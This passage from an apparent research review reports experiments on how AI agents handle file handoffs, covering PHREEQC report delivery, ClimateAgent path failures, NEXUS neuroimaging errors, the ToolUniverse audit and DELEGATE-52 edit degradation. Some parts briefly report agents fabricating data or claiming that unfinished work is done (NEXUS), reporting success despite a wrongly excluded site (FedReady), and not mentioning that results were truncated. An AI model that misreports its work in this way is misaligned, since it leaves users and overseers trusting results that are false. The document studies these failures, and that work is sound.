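| GPT-5.2 | Inline | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Inline | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Table of contents | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often with the table of contents as with inline delivery, but with the table of contents it was less likely to see that value and less likely to answer with it. Multiplying the rates for these three steps gives about 60% for inline delivery and 47% for the table of contents.

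The labels seem dependable. Zhang and colleagues compared the last simulation in each of 5,009 runs with its stored report. The two were identical in 4,971 runs and differed only in line order in the rest. They also labelled 58 runs by hand, and 52 of those labels agreed with the automatic ones. Most of the six disagreements arose because the matching number belonged to another reaction step or solution.

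With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 saw no part of the report in 60.3% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53.0%, GPT-5.4 in 41.8% and Sonnet in 10.5%. Sonnet read its own output files about as often as GPT-5.4 did, but it usually opened the report too.

Sonnet also handled the extra digits better. Sometimes, as in question 121, the value an agent saw would round to the right option but truncate to a wrong one. GPT-5.2 chose the truncated option in 26 of 35 such cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31, and Sonnet in 1 of 35. One agent wrote that its result "gives pH = 2.75065, which rounds to 2.750", so it apparently meant to round. The GPT models chose the truncated option more often when its digits matched the start of the printed number (72%) than when the two used different notations (39%). This suggests that they were matching digits instead of calculating.

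A smaller part of the loss came from agents reporting the wrong quantity, not from rounding. In some runs, the simulation produced the right value, but the agent answered from its own file, which contained a different quantity, such as the logarithm of an activity (a corrected concentration). In another run, the agent mistook the final amount of a mineral for the amount that had dissolved. In the inline run with the same input, the agent had the column of changes in view.

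Across all runs and all 158 questions, the table of contents lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9. Only GPT-5.1's drop was statistically significant after correction for testing five models. Accuracy for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 changed by no more than one percentage point.

GPT-5.4's overall accuracy hardly changed, even though the model often skipped the report and lost about ten points on the numeric questions through exposure and closure. It also computed the right value more often with the table of contents, which offset part of the loss. A developer who compared only final scores would wrongly conclude that file delivery was harmless for this model.

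GPT-5.4 behaved the same way in a version of the test where it had to supply the number itself instead of choosing from options. On 97 of 145 questions, it skipped the report and read one of its own files. In 87 of those 97 answers, it gave more digits than the report prints.

Gemini 3 Flash failed differently. It scored 50.0% with inline reports and 27.8% with the table of contents, mainly because it ran out of steps before answering in 80 of 158 runs, compared with 33 inline. When it gave a usable answer, it was right more than 90% of the time with both formats. Zhang and colleagues left it out of the main analysis because so many answers were missing, but its results show that finding the right part of a file can use up many of an agent's steps.

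### How the interventions identify the cause

The full runs can't entirely isolate the effect of how the report was delivered. An agent that receives a table of contents may go on to run different simulations. The instructions also differed, since the inline version discouraged further reading while the others told the agent to open files. Zhang and colleagues therefore took GPT-5.2's inline runs on 131 numeric questions and stopped each one at its first successful simulation. They then continued each run twice from that point, once with the report inline and once with the table of contents. Both versions had the same files, instructions and remaining steps, and neither could run the simulator again.

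Over three repetitions, the agent got 280 of 393 answers right with the report inline and 243 with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5). On the 84 questions where the saved report contained the right value, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.7%. The loss was just as large on the 115 reports that fitted inline, so long reports don't explain it.

This leaves three possible explanations: the agents can't navigate the report, they can't round numbers, or they answer from the wrong file. The agents often hadn't opened the report, and in 30 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues read by hand, only one agent had gone to the wrong section. This is evidence against navigation, which an earlier paper on the same questions had blamed.

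To separate the other two explanations, they tested two instructions. The rounding instruction told the agent to round to the nearest value and not to truncate, but did not name a file. The file instruction told the agent that the authoritative values were in `result.out`, to copy them exactly, and not to answer from the other files. If poor rounding were the whole problem, the first instruction should have helped. The table compares both with the hybrid, which included neither instruction.

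| Delivery | Model | Report unopened | Correct, if value seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of contents | GPT-5.2 | 57.0% | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| With rounding instruction | GPT-5.2 | 55.1% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| With file instruction | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| Hybrid | GPT-5.2 | 5.3% | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| Table of contents | GPT-5.1 | 48.7% | 89.3% | 53.8% |
| With rounding instruction | GPT-5.1 | 45.9% | 81.8% | 56.6% |
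| With file instruction | GPT-5.1 | 1.6% | 99.2% | 61.7% |
| Hybrid | GPT-5.1 | 1.1% | 98.5% | 61.8% |

The rounding instruction changed little. Agents that had read it still chose the truncated option in 31 of 44 cases where truncation led to a wrong answer. The file instruction eliminated such cases because the agents took the value from the report. The share of runs that computed the right value stayed about the same, as expected if the file instruction affected only what the agents read afterwards.

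The file instruction named a file, ruled out others and gave a reason, so the experiment doesn't show which part mattered most. The hybrid had nearly the same effect without any of these parts. For GPT-5.4, the file instruction raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.6%, above both of the model's inline scores (70.9% and 76.6%). With the instruction, GPT-5.4 kept the improvement in its simulations and lost much less accuracy afterwards.

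Rounding errors still account for most of GPT-5.2's loss in the full runs, which shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.8 if truncated answers count as correct. Truncation hurt its accuracy because it chose the shorter file, and rarely matters when it reads the report. For GPT-5.1, the same adjustment reduces the loss only from 10.8 points to 8.5. Even with the file instruction, GPT-5.1 stayed about five points below its inline accuracy, and the remaining gap wasn't in closure.

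Agents can answer wrongly even with the report in context. In a few runs, mostly with the report inline, the agent received both the correct value printed in the report and a longer number that truncated to a wrong option. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered correctly in only 3 of these 12 runs, while Sonnet did so in 32 of 33 similar runs. It was safest for the GPT models to read the report without opening their own file.

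Zhang and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended thinking and the GPT models at default settings, with no reasoning effort specified. They don't know whether the behaviour would persist if the models reasoned explicitly before answering. They also tested only one wording of each instruction, and the replay that held the simulation fixed covered only GPT-5.2.

### The same choice in a team

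In a multi-agent system, a simulation subagent might create both files but return only the path to `sel.out`. The orchestrator then can't choose the report, because it doesn't know the report exists. If the subagent hands over the whole directory instead, the next agent faces the same choice as GPT-5.1 did but knows less about how the files were created.

It is uncertain whether a receiving agent would make the same choice. The agent in the experiment had three possible reasons to use the shorter file: the file was quick to read, the agent knew what it had asked for, and the agent had defined the file itself. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Only the first would apply to a receiving agent, so the problem might be less common at the receiving end. The agent that produced the result would still have all three reasons to pass on its own file.

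How much an error matters would also depend on the task. A difference of 0.001 in pH rarely matters outside a test with such closely spaced options, but giving a logarithm instead of a concentration, or a final amount instead of a change, would matter in almost any task. If the next stage used such a number in a calculation, the file's format might not reveal the mistake.

A handoff can identify the authoritative file in one sentence and include a description of what the other files are for. The harness can also record which files an agent opened before it answered. That record would have shown GPT-5.4's behaviour, which was not visible from its accuracy. A fixed rule could also reject an answer if the agent never opened the required file. The section on LatticeMind discusses such checks.

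### When file delivery costs accuracy

Passing a reference to material that would have fitted in context adds a step at which an agent can fail and brings little benefit. Other controlled comparisons also show this added risk, although the size of the loss varies greatly.

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, asked agents 116 questions about long chat histories, such as when something had happened or what a user preferred. The agents searched the histories, and the harness either returned the results inline or wrote them to a file. With keyword search, writing the results to a file lowered accuracy in nine of the ten model-harness pairings and made no difference in the tenth. The average loss was about 11 points, but in two of the nine pairings the loss was a single question.

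The largest loss was for GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where accuracy fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. In Chronos, a harness that Sen and colleagues built, the same model fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, so it is hard to attribute the large loss to the model alone. Chronos gave agents some search results at the start, so they depended less on the file.

With vector search, which finds passages by meaning instead of matching words, file delivery lowered accuracy in five pairings and raised it in five, with an average change close to zero. Sen and colleagues suggest that file delivery relieves a crowded context but fails when an agent can't reliably find, open and use the results. They didn't trace individual failures, so it's unclear whether evidence substitution contributed.

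I would trust the general direction of the nine losses more than the size of any one of them, because a second experiment appears to repeat several of the inline keyword-search tests on the complete histories, with quite different scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 55.2% in the first and 81.9% in the second.

McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, found smaller and more mixed effects. The agents needed a description of a database's tables to write queries for it. McMillan either included the description in the prompt or put it in files that the agents could search. At about 6,000 tokens, it fit easily in context.

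Files raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.8% across five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but lowered it from 72.3% to 64.6% across five open-weight models. Two models accounted for most of that drop: Qwen3-32B lost 21.9 points and Llama 4 Maverick lost 13.9, while Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout barely changed. McMillan suggests that training in tool use explains the difference. The experiment used 100 distinct queries and a single run, so the 2.7-point gain is fairly weak evidence that files help when the material is short.

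McMillan also found that an unfamiliar file format can make a search harder. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 searches to find something in a compact format that it could find with 3 in YAML, a common format. A smaller file can therefore use more of an agent's context.

### When file delivery helps

References become much more useful when the material is too large to deliver whole. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, gave Codex, running GPT-5, only a question and a path to the text. The agent could search the text, read parts of it and write programs to process it. The comparison below is between this agent and GPT-5 given text in its context, on samples of 200 questions per benchmark.

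| Benchmark | Amount of text, in tokens | GPT-5 with text in context | Codex with a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 (long documents) | 188,000 | 61.00 | 61.50 |
| Oolong-Real (facts spread across a transcript) | 385,000 | 22.45 | 33.73 |
| Oolong-Synthetic (counting and comparing entries) | 536,000 | 59.22 | 71.75 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across web documents) | 750 million | 20.00 | 88.50 |
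| Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia) | 3 trillion | 27.00 | 56.00 |

At 188,000 tokens the difference is one question in 200. The benefit is clear on the longer texts, but the two largest comparisons exaggerate it. In those, GPT-5 received only a random sample of 100,000 tokens and usually couldn't have found the answer there. An agent with a conventional search tool scored 72.5 on BrowseComp-Plus and 49.0 on Natural Questions. Codex still did better, by 16 and 7 points.

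Codex also did better when the documents were stored separately. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, it scored 89% when each document was its own file in a folder and 83% when everything was in one large file. With the folder, it extracted specific lines from documents about seven times as often. An orchestrator handing off a large collection may therefore get better results from a well-organised folder than from one large file.

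*PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes the information in an agent's context from the information it can reach through tools. The system adds a searchable external memory to a coding agent. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out unfamiliar games, it matched or exceeded the best earlier results at 4.2 to 5.8 times lower token cost.

Moving material out of the context can also keep a long run from failing. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on programming tasks with context limits from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the limit was 32,000 tokens and the harness removed nothing, 78.7% of runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, overflowed the context and ended. Removing or summarising older material raised the success rate at that limit by 35.7 points on average. At 128,000 tokens, the gain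 was only 2.7 points.

But keeping the removed material available in files made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues compared deleting old tool outputs with storing them where the agent could recall them. Storage scored higher than deletion in 15 of 32 comparisons, lower in 14 and the same in 3, and averaged 0.36 points lower. In 36 of the 64 settings where recall was possible, agents never used it. A small Nemotron model used recall the most, about four times per task, but still scored 3.4 points lower than with deletion.

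The agents had already received those outputs once and could often repeat a command if they needed the result again, so this isn't quite the same as ignoring a new file. Still, it suggests that a designer shouldn't count on an agent returning to a file just because it is available.

Agents that have seen only the beginning of a result may not ask for the rest. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from software that passes data between coding agents and services such as issue trackers. Some responses were too long to deliver at once. For example, 28% of requests for the changes in a proposed code revision returned more than 8,000 tokens. The agents could have asked for the next part, but in the logs they never did. Petrova and colleagues checked this only in their own software.

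They also tested whether it helps to put the most relevant item first. Given a list of file names, five models had to choose the file most likely to contain the code for a reported problem. A better ordering put the right file first in about 70% of cases instead of 50%, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.8 points. The prompt told the models to ignore the order, so this is a weak test of whether order matters in ordinary use. It does show that the models could pick out an item further down a list once they had the list.

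The short preview that accompanies a file in a handoff may therefore matter more than its length suggests. If the preview shows the first 20 rows of a table and the problem is in row 400, the receiving agent may never find it. A preview that lists the number of rows, the missing values and the units would at least give the agent a reason to open the file.

The PHREEQC experiment suggests delivering results of moderate size inline when they fit and by reference when they don't. With GPT-5.2, this hybrid used about 59,700 input tokens per question, compared with 61,800 for the table of contents and 65,700 for inline reports. The table of contents saved only 6% over inline reports, partly because the agents took more steps, and it was less accurate than the hybrid.

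## ClimateAgent: file paths that break between agents

*CLIMATEAGENT* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that writes climate reports. In one documented failure, the last agent looked for an existing file in the wrong directory, and the system produced no report.

### The system and its scores

ClimateAgent takes a request, such as one for a map of sea surface temperatures for January 2003, and writes a report with figures. A planning agent breaks the request into subtasks and assigns each to another agent. Data agents write scripts to download data from two large weather archives. Coding agents write the programs that process the data, draw the maps and put the report together. An ordinary program, called the orchestrator, runs the subtasks in order.

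Each run has its own workspace, with downloads in `data/`, scripts in `code/` and results in `code_output/`. After every subtask, the orchestrator updates a shared record, `context.json`. It holds the request, the plan, and each script's path and printed output, but has no field for the files the script wrote. A later agent has to find those files using the plan, the printed output, the earlier code or a directory listing.

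Li and colleagues tested ClimateAgent on 85 tasks in six areas, from drought to tropical cyclones. Its reports averaged 8.32 on a scale of 1 to 10. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant working as a single agent, averaged 6.27. In a baseline that averaged 3.26, GPT-5 wrote up to four complete programs and the harness kept the first that ran.

GPT-4o graded the reports against reference solutions built by experts. In five of the six areas, its scores differed from a human expert's by about half a point or less on average. For atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), the gap was 1.9 points. The text of one of those reports read well, but the map was missing the main band, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o gave the text too much weight.

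The averages also combine report quality with completion rate. The GPT-5 baseline scored 0.00 on cyclones, which is below the scale's minimum, so a run without a report evidently counts as zero. Much of the difference between the systems therefore reflects how often each one produced a report.

### How the cyclone report failed

An absolute path gives a file's location from the top of the file system. A relative path starts from the program's working directory, so the same relative path can lead to different places in two programs.

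The cyclone task had ten subtasks. The ninth extracted the storm's central pressure and saved it as `code_output/central_pressure_2023036S12117.txt`, relative to the workspace root. An earlier subtask had saved a map of the storm in the same folder. The tenth had to read the pressure file and write the report. Its instructions contained the correct relative path, but its program started from the `code/` directory, so it looked for `code/code_output/central_pressure_2023036S12117.txt`, which didn't exist. The orchestrator stopped the run after three failed attempts, the maximum allowed, even though the map and the pressure file were both in the workspace's `code_output/` folder.

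Retries help when the next attempt might go differently. Here every attempt made the same assumption about the starting directory, even though the error message included the full path, with `code` directly followed by `code_output`.

It isn't clear where the assumption came from. Li and colleagues write that the agent behaved as if it were working in `code/`, but also that the orchestrator starts every script at the top of the workspace. Both could be true if the program built the path from its own location, since scripts are stored in `code/`. In that case, fixing the working directory wouldn't have been enough.

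The prompts are also inconsistent. One data agent's prompt gives the download folder as its working directory, while the reporting agent's prompt is written as if that agent works from the top of the workspace. For data supplied by the user, the programming prompt gives the path `../user_provided_data/` and the reporting prompt `experiments/user_provided_data/`. No working directory makes both paths lead to the same folder.

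Cyclone tasks also failed in two other tests. Li and colleagues ran one task from each area without passing information about earlier subtasks to the agents. Only the cyclone task failed to produce a report, which they attribute to inconsistent paths and working directories. They also tried DeepAgent, a general-purpose multi-agent framework, with the same tools. It failed on three of the six tasks, and on the cyclone task it looked for an existing file under the wrong relative path. DeepAgent had a tool for checking that the final report existed, but that check runs too late to catch a bad path between earlier steps.

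### Does this fit 100% completion?

Li and colleagues report that ClimateAgent completed 100% of the benchmark, but their appendix describes four failures. Three are compatible with that claim because the agents recovered.

In the first, the connection to a weather archive failed and the orchestrator tried the download again. In the second, a forecast file had the extension `.nc`, which normally means NetCDF, a common format for climate data, but it contained GRIB data. The usual software could not open it, and the file was read only after an agent chose the right reader. In the third, two of four candidate programs had syntax errors, and a download program then timed out after 120 seconds. A rewritten version with a time limit on each request finished the job.

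A report "completed" in this sense may have taken many attempts. Li and colleagues list retries for 25 tasks, none of them cyclone tasks. Of these, 20 needed at least one retry, and one needed 43 in the reporting stage alone.

The cyclone failure doesn't fit the 100% figure, because the orchestrator stopped without producing a report. The log may come from the test without shared information, in which a cyclone task also failed, or from a run that Li and colleagues later repeated. They present it as a failure of ClimateAgent and don't explain how it relates to the 100%. The safest reading is that every task produced a report in the runs they scored, not that the system always finishes.

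One of the recoveries is a little worrying. In the sea-temperature task, the reporting agent failed twice because it couldn't find the directory `code_output`, then succeeded with a version that created the directory if it was missing. But earlier subtasks had already saved files there, so the failed versions were probably looking from the wrong place. Creating the directory worked this time, but a program that does this from the wrong place will generally carry on without an error and save its output where no other agent looks for it.

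### Paths that lead to the wrong contents

The cyclone run at least stopped, but Li and colleagues found a more dangerous pattern in the Copilot and GPT-5 baselines, especially on cyclones and extreme rainfall. These tasks call outside programs, such as a storm tracker, and the baselines rarely checked whether those programs had succeeded before continuing. Their code tried to read missing files, worked on half-written datasets and plotted quantities that had never been computed. Some runs crashed, while others produced blank or meaningless maps.

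Even when a run crashes, the error may not show where the fault is. On a task about Typhoon Noru, the GPT-5 baseline stopped with an indexing error while picking out the longest storm track. The fault lay earlier, in track data that were incomplete or badly read. Li and colleagues sorted 35 failed GPT-5 tasks by type of error. The largest named group, with 9 tasks, was mismatched array shapes and missing keys. No category covered unnoticed bad inputs, so it's unknown how many of the 35 failures began that way. The baselines were single agents, so none of these cases involved a handoff.

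What happens next depends on what the program finds at the path:

| At the path | What usually happens | Would a check that the file exists and isn't empty catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| No file | An error, and the run stops | Yes |
| A file of zero bytes | An error or a blank result | Yes |
| A table with headings but no rows | A blank map, or an error several steps later | No |
| A file cut off partway | An error, or a result based on part of the data | No |
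| An older file with the same name | A normal-looking but outdated result | No |

If a previous attempt at the cyclone task had left a pressure file in `code/code_output/`, the tenth subtask would have found it and written a report with the old number. ClimateAgent makes this less likely by giving each new run a separate workspace. But a user can also resume an old run from a chosen subtask, which leaves the old files in place.

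In response to the failed download, Li and colleagues recommend skipping a download if a readable, non-empty file already exists. This saves time when a connection drops, but it also keeps files that are outdated, or incomplete but still readable.

*EasyFoam* (2026), which describes agents for fluid simulations, handles old files by recording which outputs are valid. When an agent repairs a stage, the system marks that stage's outputs and everything that depends on them as invalid. The section on coding agents covers a related problem, in which two agents write to the same file at the same time.

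Designers also differ on whether a failed step should end the run. ClimateAgent stops, whereas *WorkflowOps* (2026) passes an error message to the next agents, which may still produce partial results. Continuing can save useful work, provided the final answer mentions what is missing.

A file path can mislead an agent even if no agent opens the file. *FedReady* (2026) describes agents that prepare several sites to train a model together. In one run, while looking for suitable sites, the system treated a word in a path as evidence about the records. It left out an eligible site with 4,217 records and reported success. The agent's answer was reasonable given what it was shown, so a better model might well have done the same.

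### Errors in a neuroimaging team

It's hard to say how common path errors are. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) found in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* that research papers emphasise planning and reasoning failures, while GitHub reports concentrate on execution and tool failures. Path errors may therefore be more familiar to developers than the research literature suggests.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist*, built NEXUS, in which a supervisor directs four specialist agents that process brain scans and train a model to predict diagnoses. They sorted its errors into eight categories, three of which matter most here. File path errors include wrong paths and mistaken assumptions about where a file is. Han and colleagues call them especially common in long workflows with many intermediate files. State drift means losing an earlier decision, for example when a subject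 excluded at one stage reappears in the next. Fabrication includes inventing data and claiming that unfinished work is done.

The ClimateAgent paper compares the full team with four reduced versions on sets of 20 subjects. Each version ran five times on each of two datasets. The totals below combine all eight categories, so path errors are only part of them.

| Version | Runs finished | Errors | Errors recovered |
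|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 10 of 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Every operation described in every prompt | 10 of 10 | 38 | 22 |
| One agent instead of a team | 9 of 10 | 38 | 15 |
| Separate tool calls instead of programs | 0 of 10 | 54 | 16 |
| No ready-made imaging operations | 2 of 10 | 89 | 25 |

The reduced versions finished 21 runs in total, and in 16 of those at least one error was never fixed. Some of these errors may have been harmless, but a run counted as finished if it produced everything the task required, which is much the same test as the one behind ClimateAgent's 100%.

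The full team also left a gap in a published example run on 160 subjects. The quality-control agent could assess only 158 and rejected 24, so 134 passed. The supervisor then asked for processing of everyone who had not been excluded, and the processing agent worked on 136, which must have included the two subjects who were never assessed. A later check rejected only one of the 136, so at least one unassessed subject entered the final training data. The run didn't crash, and the paper doesn't list this as an error. The supervisor could have avoided it by asking for only the subjects who had passed.

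### The ToolUniverse audit

Partial results can also come from outside the team, through the tools its agents call. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited tools in ToolUniverse, a collection that lets agents query scientific databases. They looked for silent failures, which they define to include incomplete or ambiguous results as well as wrong ones.

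Singh and colleagues sampled 63 databases and other resources. A language model compared their websites, documentation and software interfaces to find likely problems, then wrote queries to test for them. Another agent ran several queries for each suspected problem. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the database's own interface and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects it to the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common issue, occurring 38 times.

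Every case began as a suspected problem, so the confirmed share, 46%, isn't a failure rate for ordinary use. In one place the paper describes the 15 resources as randomly selected, and in another as chosen because they had problems suitable for testing. Some cases also fit the definition only loosely. If a website offers an analysis that its programming interface lacks, the agent may be unable to request it, which is different from a call that only seems to succeed.

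One wrapper returns at most 1,000 results from a database with more than 61,000 entries. Another resource reports success but returns an empty list of trial outcomes and omits its website's notice that no results have been posted. The agent usually told the user about a failed login or an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that results might be cut off.

These tests used one agent with tools and no file handoffs. But if an agent saved the 1,000 results and passed on the path, the next agent would have even less reason to suspect that most entries were missing.

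### Which remedies were tested

For the cyclone failure, Li and colleagues recommend running every script from one declared root directory and building all paths from it. Before the report stage, the system should check that each input exists and isn't empty, and list the paths it tried. They also suggest small automated tests that compare the expected file names with what the previous subtask wrote. They didn't test these changes on the failed run.

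Li and colleagues tested whether passing file locations and earlier decisions between subtasks helped. Without this information, the score for the sea-temperature task fell from 9.0 to 5.5, while the score for the heatwave task fell only from 8.5 to 8.3. They tested only one task per area, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. ClimateAgent also checks intermediate files as it runs. Li and colleagues credit these checks for much of its reliability, but they never tested the system with only the checks turned off.

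In NEXUS, the ready-made operations declare their inputs and outputs in a fixed form. Removing these operations raised the number of errors from 11 to 89. This is good evidence that they help, but they also spare the agents a lot of difficult programming, so the result doesn't isolate their effect on file handling. For future work, Singh and colleagues propose providing each tool's limits in machine-readable form and having agents carry those limits through to the final answer.

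*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested a stricter rule, under which the next step may start only if a valid saved result exists. The test replayed shopping, customer-support and travel tasks in 540 runs, many of them interrupted. New processes then used the saved records to determine whether work could continue. They never let work continue without a valid result, but they also blocked 90 runs in which the work had been saved correctly and only the record of completion was missing. The section on LatticeMind covers the benefits of such checks when agents do the work.

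## DELEGATE-52: files that degrade as models edit them in turn

A file stays intact as agents pass it along, but its contents can degrade when one of them edits it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on long chains of edits. After 20 edits, even the three best models had lost or damaged about a quarter of the content on average.

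In the DELEGATE-52 benchmark, a model edits the same files repeatedly, each time in a fresh session that receives the current files and one instruction but no record of earlier edits. This resembles a line of agents passing a document along, except that every agent is the same model and no orchestrator coordinates them. In the main experiment, the harness supplied all files inline, so the losses didn't come from agents failing to open a file.

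### A ledger split and merged again

An edited document is hard to grade automatically because there is usually no correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing every edit with its inverse. A model that does both perfectly returns the original file, so its output can be graded against the original. Each pair is called a round trip and counts as two edits.

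One test file is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first session has to split the ledger into files by expense category. The second session receives those files and has to merge them into one ledger in date order.

Suppose the first session copies a payment of $84.50 as $48.50. The second session has no original to check against, so even a flawless merge keeps the wrong amount. The next round trip, which might convert the amounts to euros and back, starts from the damaged ledger. Some edits, such as reordering a document's sections, would destroy information even if the model made no mistakes. In those cases the instruction requires the model to record what would be lost, such as the old order, in a separate file.

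DELEGATE-52 has 310 of these work environments in 52 domains, including Python code, crystallography, recipes and weaving patterns. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 pairs of edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are related files that the edits don't require. The ledger's distractors include a chart of accounts and the organisation's expense policy. The main test ran ten round trips per environment. Most environments have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the test repeated some pairs.

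For each domain, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that breaks a file into its parts and compares them with the original's. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. If errors cut the ingredients' score to 0.5 and left the rest intact, the recipe would score

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. A score of 75% therefore means that roughly a quarter of the content is missing or wrong, not that a quarter of the wording has changed.

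### How much survived

After ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. The 19 models averaged about 50%, and the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, kept 10%.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it keeps at least 98% of a file's content after 20 edits. Python was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. In about 80% of model-domain combinations, the files lost at least a fifth of their content.

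The type of file made some difference. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 kept 97.3% of science and engineering files but 89.9% of everyday documents. Repetitive, highly structured files survived better than ordinary prose. The type of edit mattered too. Edits with one kind of operation, such as sorting, averaged 94.0%, while those with five averaged 82.6%. Splitting, merging and classifying went worse than local changes to the text, though the correlations were very weak.

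### Larger files, extra files and tools

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of document length by giving GPT-5.4 the same edits on versions of five documents ranging from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. After one round trip, the model had kept 97.3% of the content in the shortest versions and 90.1% in the longest. After ten, it had kept 91.4% and 59.9%.

Ordinary compounding is enough to explain the widening gap, though Laban and colleagues describe it as size and chain length multiplying each other's effect. If each round trip kept the same share as the first, the shortest versions would end at 76% and the longest at 35%, a wider gap than the one measured. The test covered only five domains, so the exact figures are uncertain.

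Removing the distractors raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, although the difference after one round trip was only 0.4 points. The other three models tested gained between 3 and 8 points by the end. An orchestrator that hands over a whole workspace when the next agent needs one file may therefore reduce accuracy, and a short trial might not reveal the loss.

The tool experiment is closer to a handoff by file reference. Four GPT models received only the names of the files, along with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. They did worse than with inline delivery:

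| Model | Inline, 1 round trip | Tools, 1 round trip | Inline, 10 round trips | Tools, 10 round trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 89.2% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 83.2% | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 84.4% | 49.5% | 40.4% |

After ten round trips, models scored about 6 points lower on average with tools than without. GPT-5.4's gap appeared in the first round trip and then narrowed, so tools don't seem to have made its errors compound faster, but GPT-4.1's gap doubled.

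Tools should have helped, because an agent could leave the distractors unopened, and GPT-5.4 read only 16% of them. Its score of 68.3% with tools should therefore arguably be compared with the 77.8% it scored inline without distractors, and by that comparison the loss is larger.

Laban and colleagues offer two explanations. The tools increased the number of input tokens two- to fivefold, and models tend to do worse with long inputs. The models also often wrote out whole files instead of using code to change them. GPT-4.1 used code for 10% of its edits, and GPT-5.4, the stronger model, used it for 45%.

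### The compounding formula against the data

The formula p^n, introduced earlier for a chain of independent stages, can also be used to predict how much of a file's content survives repeated round trips. If a share p survived the first round trip, and each later one kept the same share of what was left, then p^n of the original content would remain after n round trips.

| Model | Kept after 1 | Formula, after 5 | Measured, after 5 | Formula, after 10 | Measured, after 10 |
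|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 74.6% | 79.4% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 74.2% | 79.5% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 64.1% | 62.1% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% | 39.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 2.0% | 18.8% | under 0.1% | 14.7% |

All 19 models kept more content than the formula predicts, and the gap is much larger over longer chains. Laban and colleagues ran four GPT models for 50 round trips, and GPT-5.4 kept 58.7%, compared with the formula's prediction of about 5%. It was still losing content at the end, but more slowly.

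The models lost content in different patterns, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within two points of the formula for six round trips and then almost stopped losing content. GPT-5 fell below the formula at first, losing 8.5% in the first round trip and about 11.5% of the remainder in each of the next two, and it didn't rise above the formula until the seventh.

Part of the explanation is that DELEGATE-52's scores average Python programs, which hardly degrade, with documents that degrade badly. Suppose half the files lose nothing in each round trip and the other half lose 10%. The average after one round trip is 95%, so the formula predicts 0.95^10, or about 60%, after ten. But after ten round trips the first half is still at 100% and the second half is at 35%, so the true average is 67%. Whenever files differ in how easily they are damaged, the average falls more slowly than the formula predicts.

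Repetition also slows the decline. Laban and colleagues took one environment from each of 50 domains and repeated a single pair of edits ten times. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when it rotated through different pairs, although the two scores were less than a point apart after the first round trip. If an edit drops a file's comments the first time, repeating it can't drop them again. Most environments have fewer than ten pairs, so the later round trips in the main test were partly repeats, which is consistent with the flattening of the curves. Laban and colleagues suspect that ten different pairs would have caused larger losses. The stages of a real pipeline usually do different things, so the decline in its files may not slow in this way.

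GPT-5 dropped below the formula's value, so something must also work in the other direction. Damage may make later edits harder. In a sample of steps from the worst round trips, 8% of the instructions could no longer be carried out because earlier errors had removed or garbled what they referred to. It is unclear whether this explains GPT-5's early losses.

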